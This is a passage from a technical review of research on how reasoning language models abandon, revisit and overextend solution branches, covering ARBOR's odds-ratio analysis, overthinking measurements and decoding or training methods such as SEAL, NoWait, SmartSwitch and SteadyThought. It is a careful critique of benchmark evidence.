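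Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the new solutions resembled the draft. In the Game of 24, each solution can be drawn as a tree of arithmetic operations, so they compared two solutions by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without one, so the models were evidently reusing parts of its structure.

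Telling a model that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron models recovered when they identified the draft as wrong without being told, and sometimes did better than without a draft, but gpt-oss-20b still did much worse. Training gpt-oss-20b to start afresh after rejecting a draft raised its accuracy with a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6% on selected AIME 2024 problems, still below the 51.9% it scored with no draft.

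This establishes that failed reasoning can mislead a model that has already rejected it, but not how often this happens within a trace. A draft is a complete solution with a plausible answer, whereas many failed branches are a sentence or two long. Cheng and colleagues suggest that abandoned branches may have the same effect but leave the question to future work.

Some traces return to ideas the model has already rejected. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured how many failed AIME 2025 traces repeatedly resumed from a point that the model had already found to be wrong. With ordinary random sampling, the share was 48% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 38% for the 7B version and 28% for the 14B version. The share was higher for all three when they always chose the most probable token. These results fit the idea that a rejected branch can continue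 to influence later reasoning, especially in small models. However, the comparison doesn't include successful traces, which may contain such returns too.

### More steps, more errors

Extra reasoning could also lower accuracy without misleading the model, because each step is another chance to make an error. In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy therefore follows an inverted U as the number of steps grows, since each step is too hard when there are too few and errors accumulate when there are too many. In their theory, the model can make an error at every step either in choosing the next sub-question or in answering it. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each sub-question easier to answer but requires the model to choose more of them.

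Four Qwen2.5 models, which are conventional rather than reasoning models, attempted difficult MATH problems 60 times each, with solutions of varying length. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and at 4 steps for the one with 72 billion. Harder problems needed more steps. In the same study, small models learned to add long lists of numbers, with a variable number of additions per step. On problems with 24 additions, they were right 96% of the time with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24.

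These figures don't quite fit the theory. If every step has to be right, 96% accuracy over 5 steps means an error rate of about 0.8% per step, and 68% over 24 steps means about 1.6%. Under the theory, the rate should fall, since the smaller steps are easier. Something seems to make the steps of a long chain less reliable.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, offer an explanation. They propose that a model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, becomes more diffuse as the chain grows, so the error rate rises with each step. With the values they fitted to GPT-4o, it is

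error at step i = 0.02 + 0.001 × i

chance that a run of steps is correct ≤ exp(−sum of their errors)

Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps. If the model starts on it immediately, the error rates for steps 1 to 20 add up to 0.61, and the chance of success is at most 54%. If the model first spends 20 steps on a failed branch, the solution takes up steps 21 to 40, whose error rates add up to 1.01, and the chance is at most 36%. The branch lowers the maximum chance of success by 18 percentage points, whatever it contains. If the error rate were a constant 2% per step, the branch would have no such effect, because the solution's steps would be equally reliable in either position.

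Guo and colleagues tested twelve models on tasks that require exact tracking of a changing state, such as rearranging a list by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o's accuracy was 78% on puzzles that need 10 swaps and 34% on those that need 30. But puzzles with more swaps are also harder, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a step's position in the trace. The link to attention is also uncertain. Attention became more diffuse with each step, but Guo and colleagues estimate that this accounts for only about 11% of the required rise in errors, and they didn't measure the rest. They limit their claims to exact tracking, which is only part of what a model does when solving a mathematics problem.

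*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) derives the best length for a chain of thought from the number of options at each step. In its theory, the error in choosing among m options is proportional to m^(2/d), where d describes the complexity of the model's internal representation. When d is 2, the error is proportional to m, so choosing directly among 1,000 answers gives an error of 1,000 in arbitrary units. Three successive choices among 10 options give a total of 3 × 10 = 30. Seven steps with about 2.7 options each give 19, which is close to the minimum. With 30 steps the total rises again to 38, because that is more steps than the problem needs and each step adds some risk of error.

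Tests on Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 mostly show the lowest error at a middle length, though the authors say this doesn't prove that a best length exists. They divided the AIME problems into the groups that gave the clearest signal, and the hardest group still had no clear best length.

None of these theories describes a model that tries an idea, rejects it and goes back. Wu and colleagues deliberately left backtracking out of their addition task, and Nadgir and colleagues treat a trace as one path through a tree, with no returns. Applying them to failed branches therefore takes some extrapolation:

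| Explanation | Effect of removing a failed branch | Effect of neutral text in its place |
|---|---|---|
| The branch misleads the model | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises |
| Errors add up at a constant rate | No change, unless later steps use results from the branch | No change, with the same exception |
| Errors become more likely with depth | Accuracy rises | No change |
| Each problem has a best depth | Accuracy rises if the trace is too long | No change |

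The final column shows why neutral text would be a useful control. There is evidence that both length and content can matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work in which longer inputs lowered performance even when the added text was only whitespace. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) held length constant by measuring accuracy at the hundredth turn of a long, simple task, and varied the number of mistakes in the model's earlier turns. More mistakes led to lower accuracy, even in larger models. According to the summary of that study in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, however, the effect disappeared when the models used their thinking mode. The mistakes in that task were in earlier answers, whereas a failed branch is part of the model's current reasoning.

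## Does leaving a viable branch cost the answer or only tokens?

In *ARBOR*, Li and colleagues conclude that a model that leaves a viable branch usually uses more tokens but still reaches the correct answer. They studied three kinds of puzzle for which a program can decide whether a branch is viable. Measuring the effect of leaving a viable branch requires this information, and no program can provide it for most mathematics problems.

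### How ARBOR tests whether a branch is viable

ZebraLogic puzzles give clues about who lives in which house and what each person likes or owns. The 24 Game asks for a way to make 24 from four numbers. PlanBench asks for a sequence of actions, such as moving blocks one at a time until they form a required stack. Qwen3-8B attempted about 4,000 of these problems three times each, with a limit of 8,192 tokens (16,000 on PlanBench). Li and colleagues excluded the problems they had used to develop their method, which left 11,718 traces to analyse.

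ARBOR processes each trace in three stages:

1. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, labels each step with one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, checking a result or closing a branch. It also puts the content into a standard form, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same fact.
2. An ordinary program adds the step to a tree. Each node holds a result and the state of the solution at that point, such as the houses filled in so far or the numbers still unused.
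3. The program tests whether a correct solution is still possible from that state. On ZebraLogic it uses the puzzle's only solution, in the 24 Game it works through the arithmetic on the remaining numbers, and on PlanBench it runs a planner.

ARBOR records a branch abandonment when the model leaves a hypothesis that passes this test, even if the model returns to it later. In one 24 Game trace with the numbers 1, 7, 8 and 12, Qwen3-8B considered multiplying 12 by 2 and tried to make 2 from the other numbers. It computed 7 − 1 = 6, considered division, and then switched to 12 − 8. The original idea would have worked, because 8 − 7 + 1 = 2.

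In 67% of abandonments on ZebraLogic, 53% in the 24 Game and 41% on PlanBench, the model left a node before adding anything below it. These nodes resemble the undeveloped proposals that make up excessive branching, except that a program has confirmed that their branches were viable.

### Do experts agree with the labels?

Four researchers in natural language processing checked a sample of the steps flagged by ARBOR, along with steps flagged by simpler methods, including a search for switching words. For underthinking, they confirmed 14 of ARBOR's 44 decided cases (32%) and 12 of the word search's 44 (27%). A difference of two cases is too small to show that ARBOR is more precise. ARBOR's confirmation rate was much higher for other failures, at 77% for continuing after a correct solution and 78% for unsupported deductions.

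The 32% may understate ARBOR's precision, because a viable branch can look hopeless to a reader. In 11 cases the experts couldn't tell from the text whether the branch would have worked. After Li and colleagues showed them ARBOR's records of those branches, the experts settled nine of the cases and agreed with the viability test on seven. They judged most of the other cases from the text alone. Still, some of the recorded abandonments are probably wrong, which affects every result that depends on them.

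The word search misses most abandonments, because only a quarter of those ARBOR recorded contained a switching word. About half of the switches it does flag are justified.

This helps explain a result in *Know When to Stop* (2026), a study of Nemotron-4B on AIME 2024. Among traces of similar length, wrong ones contained more unproductive self-reflection, measured partly by phrases such as "let me try another way". A stuck model will leave one dead branch after another, so such phrases could be more common in wrong traces even if leaving viable branches did no harm.

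### What the odds ratios show

Li and colleagues measured the effect on answers with odds ratios. If p is the chance that a trace ends in a wrong answer, then

odds = p / (1 − p)

odds ratio = odds for traces with an abandonment / odds for traces without one

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. If 25% of the traces without a given failure are wrong (odds of 1/3), an odds ratio of 1.07 means that 26% of the traces with that failure are wrong, and an odds ratio of 2.90 means that 49% are. Li and colleagues used a statistical model to compare traces of the same length on the same task, and left out traces that had reached the token limit.

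The table shows their results for five types of failure. The cost in tokens is the median for a single event.

| Failure | Share of the trace's tokens | Odds ratio for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a viable branch | 20.8% | 1.07 |
| Rejecting a viable branch for a false reason | 37.5% | 0.87 |
| Dropping an achievable subgoal | 46.7% | 1.24 |
| Deriving something that earlier results rule out | 2.6% | 2.90 |
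| Carrying on after a complete, correct solution | 0.7% | 0.08 |

The first three failures use many tokens but have odds ratios near 1. The fourth, an infeasible derivation, uses few tokens but has an odds ratio far from 1. In a 24 Game trace with the numbers 4, 6, 8 and 10, Qwen3-8B calculated 6/(10 − 8) = 3 and then 8 × 3 = 24, using the 8 twice. Its next check flagged the unused 4 but not the repeated 8. On every task, later checks caught fewer than a third of such errors. In the 24 Game, 65% of wrong answers depended on an infeasible derivation, compared with 1% of correct ones.

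The waste from one abandonment is probably smaller than the 20.8%, although a trace can contain several abandonments. After an abandonment, Li and colleagues count every token outside the branch until the model returns to it. If the model never returns, they count everything to the end of the trace, including any work that solves the problem another way.

### Why an odds ratio of 0.08 can hide a lost answer

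Continuing after reaching a complete, correct solution has by far the lowest odds ratio in the table, yet Li and colleagues class it as a failure that reduces correctness. In one example, Qwen3-8B found (4 × 6) × (11 − 10) = 24 but then began trying other combinations, starting with 11 + 10.

The odds ratio is low because a model can carry on past a solution only if it has already found one. The comparison group includes all the traces that never found a solution, so the traces that carry on look much better by comparison. The harm is visible only in the traces that failed, either by ending wrong or by running out of tokens. Of these, 17% on ZebraLogic, 31% in the 24 Game and 15% on PlanBench had contained a complete, correct solution.

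But carrying on rarely has this result. In the 24 Game, 57% of all traces carried on after a correct solution. At most 22% of traces failed, 31% of the failures had contained a solution, and 62% of those had carried on in this way. So the share of all traces that both carried on and failed is at most

0.22 × 0.31 × 0.62 ≈ 4%

More than nine in ten of the traces that continued after reaching a correct solution still ended with a correct answer. Continuing may not have caused all the failures, because many of the failed traces also contained an infeasible derivation at or after the correct solution.

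### Does leaving a viable branch really cost only tokens?

The best evidence for Li and colleagues' verdict comes from comparing attempts at the same problem. Qwen3-8B gave both right and wrong answers to 785 problems. Within these, the odds ratio for leaving a viable branch was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.02), while the odds ratio for an infeasible derivation rose to 4.57. With difficulty and length held constant, leaving a viable branch showed no sign of making a wrong answer more likely.

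The average conceals large differences between tasks, however.

| | ZebraLogic | 24 Game | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 70.2% | 78.0% | 25.6% |
| Traces cut off at the token limit | 27.0% | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| Traces that leave a viable branch | 44% | 60% | 38% |
| How often the model returns to the branch | 43% | 71% | 22% |
| Median tokens before it returns or the trace ends | 948 | 430 | 2,886 |
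| Association with wrong answers | Not significant | Fewer | More |

In the 24 Game, traces that left a viable branch were less likely to be wrong than others of the same length, but on PlanBench they were more likely to be wrong. The model returned to abandoned branches most often in the 24 Game and least often on PlanBench. Returning may protect the answer, but with only three tasks, other differences between them could explain the pattern equally well.

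In the study, the median share of tokens that come after an abandonment is 33.0% in wrong traces and 14.6% in correct ones. More than 80% of the wrong answers come from PlanBench, where this share is high overall (37.6%, compared with 12.5% in the 24 Game). The difference between wrong and correct traces may therefore reflect the mix of tasks more than any harm from abandonment, so it does not necessarily contradict the verdict.

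Comparing traces of equal length creates a harder problem, because an abandonment makes a trace longer. Suppose that it lengthens a trace from 4,000 tokens to 6,000, and that 10% of 4,000-token traces and 20% of 6,000-token traces are wrong, whatever they contain. Abandonment then doubles the share of wrong answers, and a simple comparison gives

(0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9) = 2.25

Li and colleagues' odds ratios are adjusted for trace length, so they measure only the harm that doesn't work through length. If leaving a viable branch did harm only by making the trace longer, the odds ratio among traces of equal length would be 1, and the results would show no harm. Dropping the adjustment wouldn't solve this, since hard problems also make traces both longer and more often wrong. Much of the harm could work through length. In the 24 Game, length alone is enough to tell a wrong trace from a correct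 one about 80% of the time.

The token limit makes it even harder to separate wasted tokens from lost answers. On ZebraLogic, the model rarely gave a wrong answer but often ran out of tokens. After abandoning a branch, it used a median of 948 tokens working elsewhere, more than a tenth of the limit. When a trace runs out just before the solution, using those tokens elsewhere also loses the answer.

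Li and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of only 0.64 for being cut off when a trace leaves a viable branch. But this also compares traces of equal length, and every trace that is cut off has reached the token limit. Few completed traces are that long, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether abandonment uses up the budget.

Staying in dead branches seems to waste more tokens than leaving viable ones. When Li and colleagues compared attempts at the same ZebraLogic puzzle, the median trace that ran out of tokens had spent 5,065 on dead branches, compared with 2,588 for one that finished. In the traces that ran out, the model may have needed to give up on branches sooner. The two faults can also be connected, because a model that leaves a viable branch may go straight into a dead one.

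Two further problems could make abandonment look more harmless than it is. First, a model can leave a viable branch only if it has found one, so the comparison group, as with the odds ratio of 0.08, includes traces in which the model never found one. Such traces may be rare on these puzzles.

Second, errors in ARBOR's labels tend to push odds ratios towards 1. Suppose that half of wrong traces and a quarter of correct ones actually contain an abandonment, which gives an odds ratio of 3. If ARBOR recorded an abandonment in 70% of the traces that had one and in 40% of those that didn't, it would find abandonment in 55% of wrong traces and 47.5% of correct ones, and the measured odds ratio would be only 1.35. These rates are invented, but the experts' low agreement makes some such effect likely.

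The odds ratios also come from a single model, Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters leave viable branches about as often per step, but they did not calculate the effects of doing so for those models. They don't extend their claims to mathematical proofs or agents, where a viable branch is hard to define.

Li and colleagues matched steps at which the model left a viable branch with similar steps at which it could have left but didn't, and used them to predict when the model would leave. Comparing how those two groups of traces ended would be a more direct test of the effect of leaving, and would not require holding length constant.

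Despite these limits, ARBOR is better evidence than a score based only on wrong answers, like the underthinking score of Wang and colleagues. Abandoned good ideas in wrong answers are not evidence of harm if they are just as common in right ones. In the 24 Game, 60% of traces left a viable branch and only 22% failed, so at least 38% of all traces, or about half of the correct ones, left a viable branch and still ended correct.

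### Right answers that later reasoning loses

ARBOR can detect a lost solution only if the model wrote one down. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest point at which a model could have answered correctly, whether or not it had stated an answer. They split each trace into steps at line breaks and cut it off before the first step and after each one. At each cut, they added a sentence in which the model announces that it has suddenly found the answer, then the start of a final answer for the model to complete. They counted the shortest initial part of the trace that led to the correct answer as sufficient reasoning.

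Everything after that point is overthinking by their definition. It is "verbose" if the final answer is still correct and "harmful" if it is wrong:

harmful rate = questions answered correctly at some cut but wrongly at the end / all questions

Most of their tests used models that reason about images. Harmful rates ranged from 3.9% for one model on science diagrams to about 23% for another on visual mathematics problems. They also tested two models on text alone, with these results:

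| Model and test | Accuracy at the end | Accuracy at the ideal stopping point | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

The last column adds no independent evidence. A question counts as correct at the ideal stopping point if the model was right at any cut, so the gain over final accuracy equals the harmful rate by definition.

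As in Zhai and colleagues' measure of redundancy, a correct answer at one cut may also be a lucky guess. Qwen3's traces on AIME averaged 372 steps, and AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If each forced answer were an independent blind guess, the chance of at least one hit would be

1 − 0.999³⁷³ ≈ 31%

Successive answers in a trace are usually similar, which lowers this figure, but having even a rough idea of the answer raises it. Guessing correctly by chance is much easier on GPQA because each question has only four options.

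Caldarella and colleagues answer this objection by comparing answer formats. On the image tests, harmful overthinking affected 24% of solved questions with free-form answers but only 11% of those with multiple-choice answers. If lucky guesses were the main cause, the multiple-choice rate should be higher, because guessing is easier with a list of options. They suggest that a fixed list keeps the model from drifting away from a correct answer. This is a fair argument against luck as the only explanation, but the two formats use different questions. If the free-form questions were harder, the model would have more wrong final answers and therefore more opportunities to lose a right one.

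Sampling several answers at each cut reduces the role of luck. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* sampled 16 answers per cut and compared average accuracy at the end of each trace with accuracy at its best point. Across six models, accuracy at the end was lower by 1.8 percentage points on MATH500, 4.9 on AIME and 17.0 on GPQA. The AIME figure is far below the 33.3% in the table. These gaps are probably overestimates, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be higher than the true accuracy. If a model's true accuracy were 50% at all of 32 cuts, the best measurement would be around 75% on average. In most cases, later steps left accuracy unchanged.

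*First Try Matters* instead counted only the answers that a model writes on its own. Later reasoning rarely changed the first answer, but final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers. In mathematics, then, continuing to reason corrected more answers than it made wrong.

### Do models lose answers by branching?

A model can lose a correct answer without starting a new branch. Caldarella and colleagues had a language model classify 4,842 harmful traces from the image tests by comparing each trace's last correct cut with its end. Most of the errors were misreadings of the image or faulty logic, and calculation errors were not the largest group for any combination of model and benchmark. In one trace, the model correctly counted six missing bricks, then rechecked the picture and settled on five.

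In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) read 80 cases in which a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had changed a correct AIME answer to a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly expressed doubt about the correct answer and rejected it. In another 16, it tried another valid method but made a mistake in carrying it out. These 16 are the clearest cases of branching turning a correct answer into a wrong one.

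Their wider counts of such changes are unreliable. They report 31 losses of a correct answer from 1,000 tokens onwards but 79 from 12,000 tokens onwards. The first range includes the second, so its count should be at least as high.

### Does shorter reasoning keep the right answer?

Nobody can use the ideal stopping point in practice, because finding it requires the correct answer. On the image tests, Caldarella and colleagues therefore tried a simple rule that stops a trace once the forced answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps.

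| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Steps | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Same answer for five steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Same answer for two steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

They conclude that shortening removes verbose overthinking but not the harmful kind. The fall in accuracy supports this, but the rise in the harmful rate is doubtful. Accuracy plus the harmful rate should equal the share of questions the model answered correctly at any point. Cutting traces short can't increase that share, yet the sum rises from 76.6% without a rule to 82.7% with the five-step rule, so the rows can't all describe the same traces under the same definition.

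*First Try Matters* provides a cleaner figure for mathematics. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer saved 30% of its tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The largest loss was 5.8 points, on AIME 2025. Stopping at the first answer prevents the model from abandoning a correct answer, but also from correcting a wrong one.

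## Can branching be reduced without losing accuracy?

Stopping a trace early leaves everything before the cut unchanged, so it does little for a model that has written only half-developed ideas. Other methods make the model switch between ideas less often as it reasons, which also tests whether switching hurts accuracy. If accuracy rises when the model switches less, the switches were probably causing wrong answers. If only the token count falls, they were mostly wasting tokens. The test works only if the method changes little besides switching, and most methods change more than that.

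### Making a switch less likely

The most targeted method comes from Wang and colleagues, who coined the term underthinking. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its logit) / sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

The thought-switching penalty lowers the logits of words such as "alternatively" near the start of a thought:

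new logit = logit − α, if the token is a switching word and the current thought is less than β tokens old

All other logits stay the same. After trying various combinations on AIME problems from 2022 and 2023, Wang and colleagues chose α = 3 and β = 600. Suppose that a model would write "Alternatively" with a probability of 30%. Subtracting 3 from the logit multiplies the word's weight by e⁻³, or about 0.05:

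new probability = (0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7) ≈ 2%

The model can still switch thoughts when a switch is very likely, since the penalty lowers a probability of 98% only to about 71%. The penalty ends 600 tokens after the thought begins.

The table shows the results, averaged over 32 responses per problem.

| Test set and model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, penalty | Switching words, normal | Switching words, penalty |
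|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500-Hard, QwQ-32B-Preview | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, QwQ-32B-Preview | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024, QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| AIME 2024, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in all five rows, which suggests that some switches had been preventing correct answers. But larger reductions in switching did not always bring larger gains. QwQ gained 5.8 points on AIME with only 14% fewer switching words, while DeepSeek-R1 used 59% fewer and gained one point, which could be chance. Perhaps a few early switches did most of the harm in QwQ. The penalty also raised the share of AIME problems that QwQ solved at least once in 16 attempts from 62.7% to 74.0%, so persisting longer within each attempt did not narrow the range of problems it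 could solve.

Wang and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway. Its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.4%, and it still used 12.0 switching words per response. Since the prompt hardly changed the model's behaviour, this result is weak evidence about whether persistence would have helped.

Other groups found smaller effects. In *SmartSwitch*, the penalty raised the AIME 2024 score of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 28.9% to 31.3%. Peng and colleagues tried it on four models. Three gained 0.4 to 2.9 points on AIME 2024, while Qwen3-8B lost 3.8.

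### Is the problem "alternatively" or "wait"?

Switching and rechecking often occur together, but they are different habits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, penalised the words for each habit separately. They also tried a method of their own, which steers the model's hidden states. These are the accuracies on MATH500:

| Model | Normal | Penalty on switching words | Penalty on rechecking words | SEAL |
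|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.0% | 68.2% | 75.0% | 78.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.8% | 86.2% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 90.4% | 90.2% | 88.8% | 91.0% |

Penalizing switching words never changed the score by more than 1.2 points, or six problems out of 500. Penalizing words such as "wait" raised the smallest model's score by 8 points and lowered the largest model's by 1.6. Repeated checking therefore seems to have caused more wrong answers than branching did in the small models.

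SEAL acts against both habits at once. It first splits traces at blank lines and sorts the pieces by keyword. As *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes the rules, a piece that starts with "Alternatively" or contains "another approach" is a transition. One that starts with "Wait" or contains "let me check" is a reflection, and any other piece is execution. SEAL then takes the hidden state at the blank line belonging to each piece and computes

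steering vector = average state for execution − average state for reflections and transitions

While the model reasons, SEAL adds this vector to the hidden state at every blank line, in one layer of the model:

new state = old state + α × steering vector

If hidden states had only two numbers, the averages might be (2, 1) for execution and (1, 3) for the rest. The vector would be the difference, (1, −2), and adding it with α = 1 would change a state of (1.5, 2) to (2.5, 0). The state at a blank line influences the first word of the next piece, so the change makes the model more likely to continue its calculation than to write "Wait" or "Alternatively". A vector computed from mathematics problems also improved programming, raising the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench from 18.5% to 28.5% and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 44.5% to 51.7%.

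But in these tests the models always chose their most probable token, the setting in which small distilled models are most likely to get stuck in loops. Steering a model away from "wait" could raise accuracy just by breaking a loop. When Peng and colleagues used ordinary random sampling instead, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 82.0% on MATH500 without SEAL and 82.6% with it. In the original test, it reached only 78.0% with SEAL. Much of the 11-point gain in the table therefore probably came from breaking loops.

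### Banning the words altogether

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) goes further with NoWait, a method that makes certain words almost impossible for the model to write at any point. The researchers collected frequent words from QwQ-32B's reasoning, then found every token in a model's vocabulary that contains one of them and removed unreasonable matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". The list includes "alternatively" and "another", but also "check", "verify", "now" and "any". NoWait therefore tests the effect of suppressing many habits, not only branching.

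| Model | AIME 2024, normal | AIME 2024, NoWait | AIME 2025, normal | AIME 2025, NoWait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 73.3% | 71.3% | 66.7% | 68.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.0% | 69.3% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 64.4% |

Responses were 14% to 31% shorter, while accuracy went up in three cases and down in three. The largest change, 3.3 points, was only five responses out of 150 (five runs on 30 problems). This suggests that the banned words mostly made these models' responses longer, with little effect on accuracy. The models still checked their work under the ban. In one example, Qwen3-32B noticed that one root of an equation was invalid and discarded it without writing "wait".

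### Going back to promising ideas

A penalty or ban treats every switch alike, although *ARBOR* found that about half of the switches flagged by keywords were justified. *SmartSwitch* tries to undo only the bad ones:

1. A program watches the trace for a phrase such as "Alternatively".
2. A process reward model, which is a separate model trained to score steps of reasoning, rates the thought that the reasoning model is about to leave.
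3. If the score is above 0.7, the program deletes the switch and goes back to the end of that thought.
4. It inserts a prompt saying that the idea seems promising and is worth exploring further, and the reasoning model continues from there.

The program does this at most three times per problem. Reported accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 40.0% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and from 79.5% to 86.7% for QwQ-32B. On AIME 2025, reported accuracy rose from 30.0% to 53.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Responses on AIME 2024 became shorter for four of the five models.

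These gains depend on a threshold of exactly 0.70. If they were reliable, they would be the strongest evidence that abandoning good ideas makes models miss correct answers. The table shows the change from each model's normal score on AIME 2024, in percentage points. Thresholds of 0.69 and 0.71 gave identical scores, so they share a column.

| Model | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.69 or 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
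| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +11.1 | +1.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +11.2 | −12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +7.0 | +0.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +4.1 | −9.3 |
| QwQ-32B | +7.2 | −6.2 |

Moving the threshold by 0.01 should change few decisions, yet it removes most or all of the gain for every model and leaves three of them clearly below their normal scores. A real effect would be unlikely to peak so sharply. The scores with SmartSwitch are also all multiples of 1/30, as they would be after a single run on the 30 problems. The paper describes them as averages of 32 runs, but such an average would be a multiple of 1/30 only about one time in 32. The results are therefore weak evidence for SmartSwitch.

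### Training a model to persist

Peng and colleagues' SteadyThought also tries to discourage only unnecessary switches, but it does so through training. It has five steps:

1. The model writes solutions to 1,051 olympiad-level mathematics problems.
2. A program looks for switches at the blank lines. A blank line counts as a switch if the next step opens with a phrase such as "another approach", or if the model's entropy is high on both sides of it. The second rule catches switches that have no keyword, such as "Let me think about the coordinates".
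3. The program forces the model to finish each thought without switching, as in the test described earlier. The thought counts as promising if the answer is correct.
4. For each promising thought, the program forms a preference pair. The forced continuation is the preferred text, and whatever the model originally wrote after the thought is the rejected text.
5. Training makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected text.

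The last step minimises a loss for each pair:

margin = β × (average log-probability per token of the preferred text − the same average for the rejected text) − γ

loss = log(1 + e^(−margin))

For the smallest model, β is 2 and γ is 1. If both texts start with an average log-probability of −0.5, the margin is −1 and the loss is 1.31. If training moves the averages to −0.4 and −1.2, the margin becomes 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.44. Averaging per token matters because the rejected text is usually much longer. If the log-probabilities were summed instead, its length could affect the margin more than its content does.

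Only 12–14% of the thoughts produced a usable pair, but this still gave each model about 1,800 to 2,100 pairs. The original text is the rejected option in each pair even if it led to the right answer, so the training favours shorter reasoning as well as persistence.

Showing the model what to avoid appears to be important. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the forced continuations alone, its AIME 2024 score fell from 27.5% to 20.8%. Training it on preference pairs instead raised the score to 30.8%.

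The table compares SteadyThought with the earlier methods on MATH500, AIME 2024, GSM8K and LiveCodeBench. It shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the change in the average number of tokens.

| Method | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching penalty | +0.5, −1.3% | +1.8, −1.2% | +1.2, −0.1% | +0.1, +0.8% |
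| NoWait | −3.0, −42.4% | +0.9, −22.2% | −3.9, −25.5% | +0.8, −17.7% |
| SEAL | −1.1, −20.8% | +2.4, −9.2% | +1.1, −1.7% | +2.8, −10.0% |
| SteadyThought | +1.9, −30.0% | +4.0, −34.5% | +2.3, −19.3% | +2.9, −20.4% |

SteadyThought had the highest average accuracy for every model and cut token use by 19% to 35%. The trained models also switched less on problems they had solved before training. The effect carried over to a Chinese mathematics exam, although all the training data was in English. Qwen3-8B used 58% fewer tokens on the exam, and its accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.4%.

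The token savings are convincing, but the accuracy gains are less certain. Most of Qwen3-8B's 4.0-point gain comes from LiveCodeBench, where its score rose from 71.8% to 83.2%. Every other method in the table also raised this score by 8.5 to 11.6 points, even the switching penalty, which shortened the responses by less than 1%. This suggests that the baseline score of 71.8% was unusually low. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B gained 2.5 points with the chosen entropy threshold but only 0.8 with a slightly higher or lower one. Each score is an average of eight runs, so such differences could easily be due to chance.

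### Better persistence or fewer unfinished traces?

A method that shortens traces can raise a score without improving the reasoning, because a trace that reaches the token budget usually counts as wrong:

score = share of traces that finish × accuracy of the traces that finish

If 75% of traces finish and 80% of those are correct, the score is 60%. If shorter reasoning lets 85% finish and accuracy among them stays at 80%, the score rises to 68%.

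This matters especially for SteadyThought, because Peng and colleagues limited each response to 14,336 tokens. Under that limit, Qwen3-8B scored 62.1% on AIME 2024 before training and 64.6% after. Huang and colleagues reported 73.2% for the same model without such training, with responses averaging 15,920 tokens, which is more than Peng and colleagues allowed. Other settings may also have differed, but the limit probably lowered the model's score by far more than SteadyThought raised it. Repeating the comparison with a higher limit would show how much of the gain remains.

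One of Peng and colleagues' examples fits the budget explanation. Qwen3-8B had to find three coefficients, p, q and r, whose correct values were 6, 31 and −1. By its third thought, it was checking the correct value of p. In its tenth, it was still testing the complete correct answer by another method, and it ran out of tokens in its eleventh. The trace switched thoughts often, but it failed because the model kept checking its answer instead of giving it. After training, the model finished in four thoughts and 7,413 tokens.

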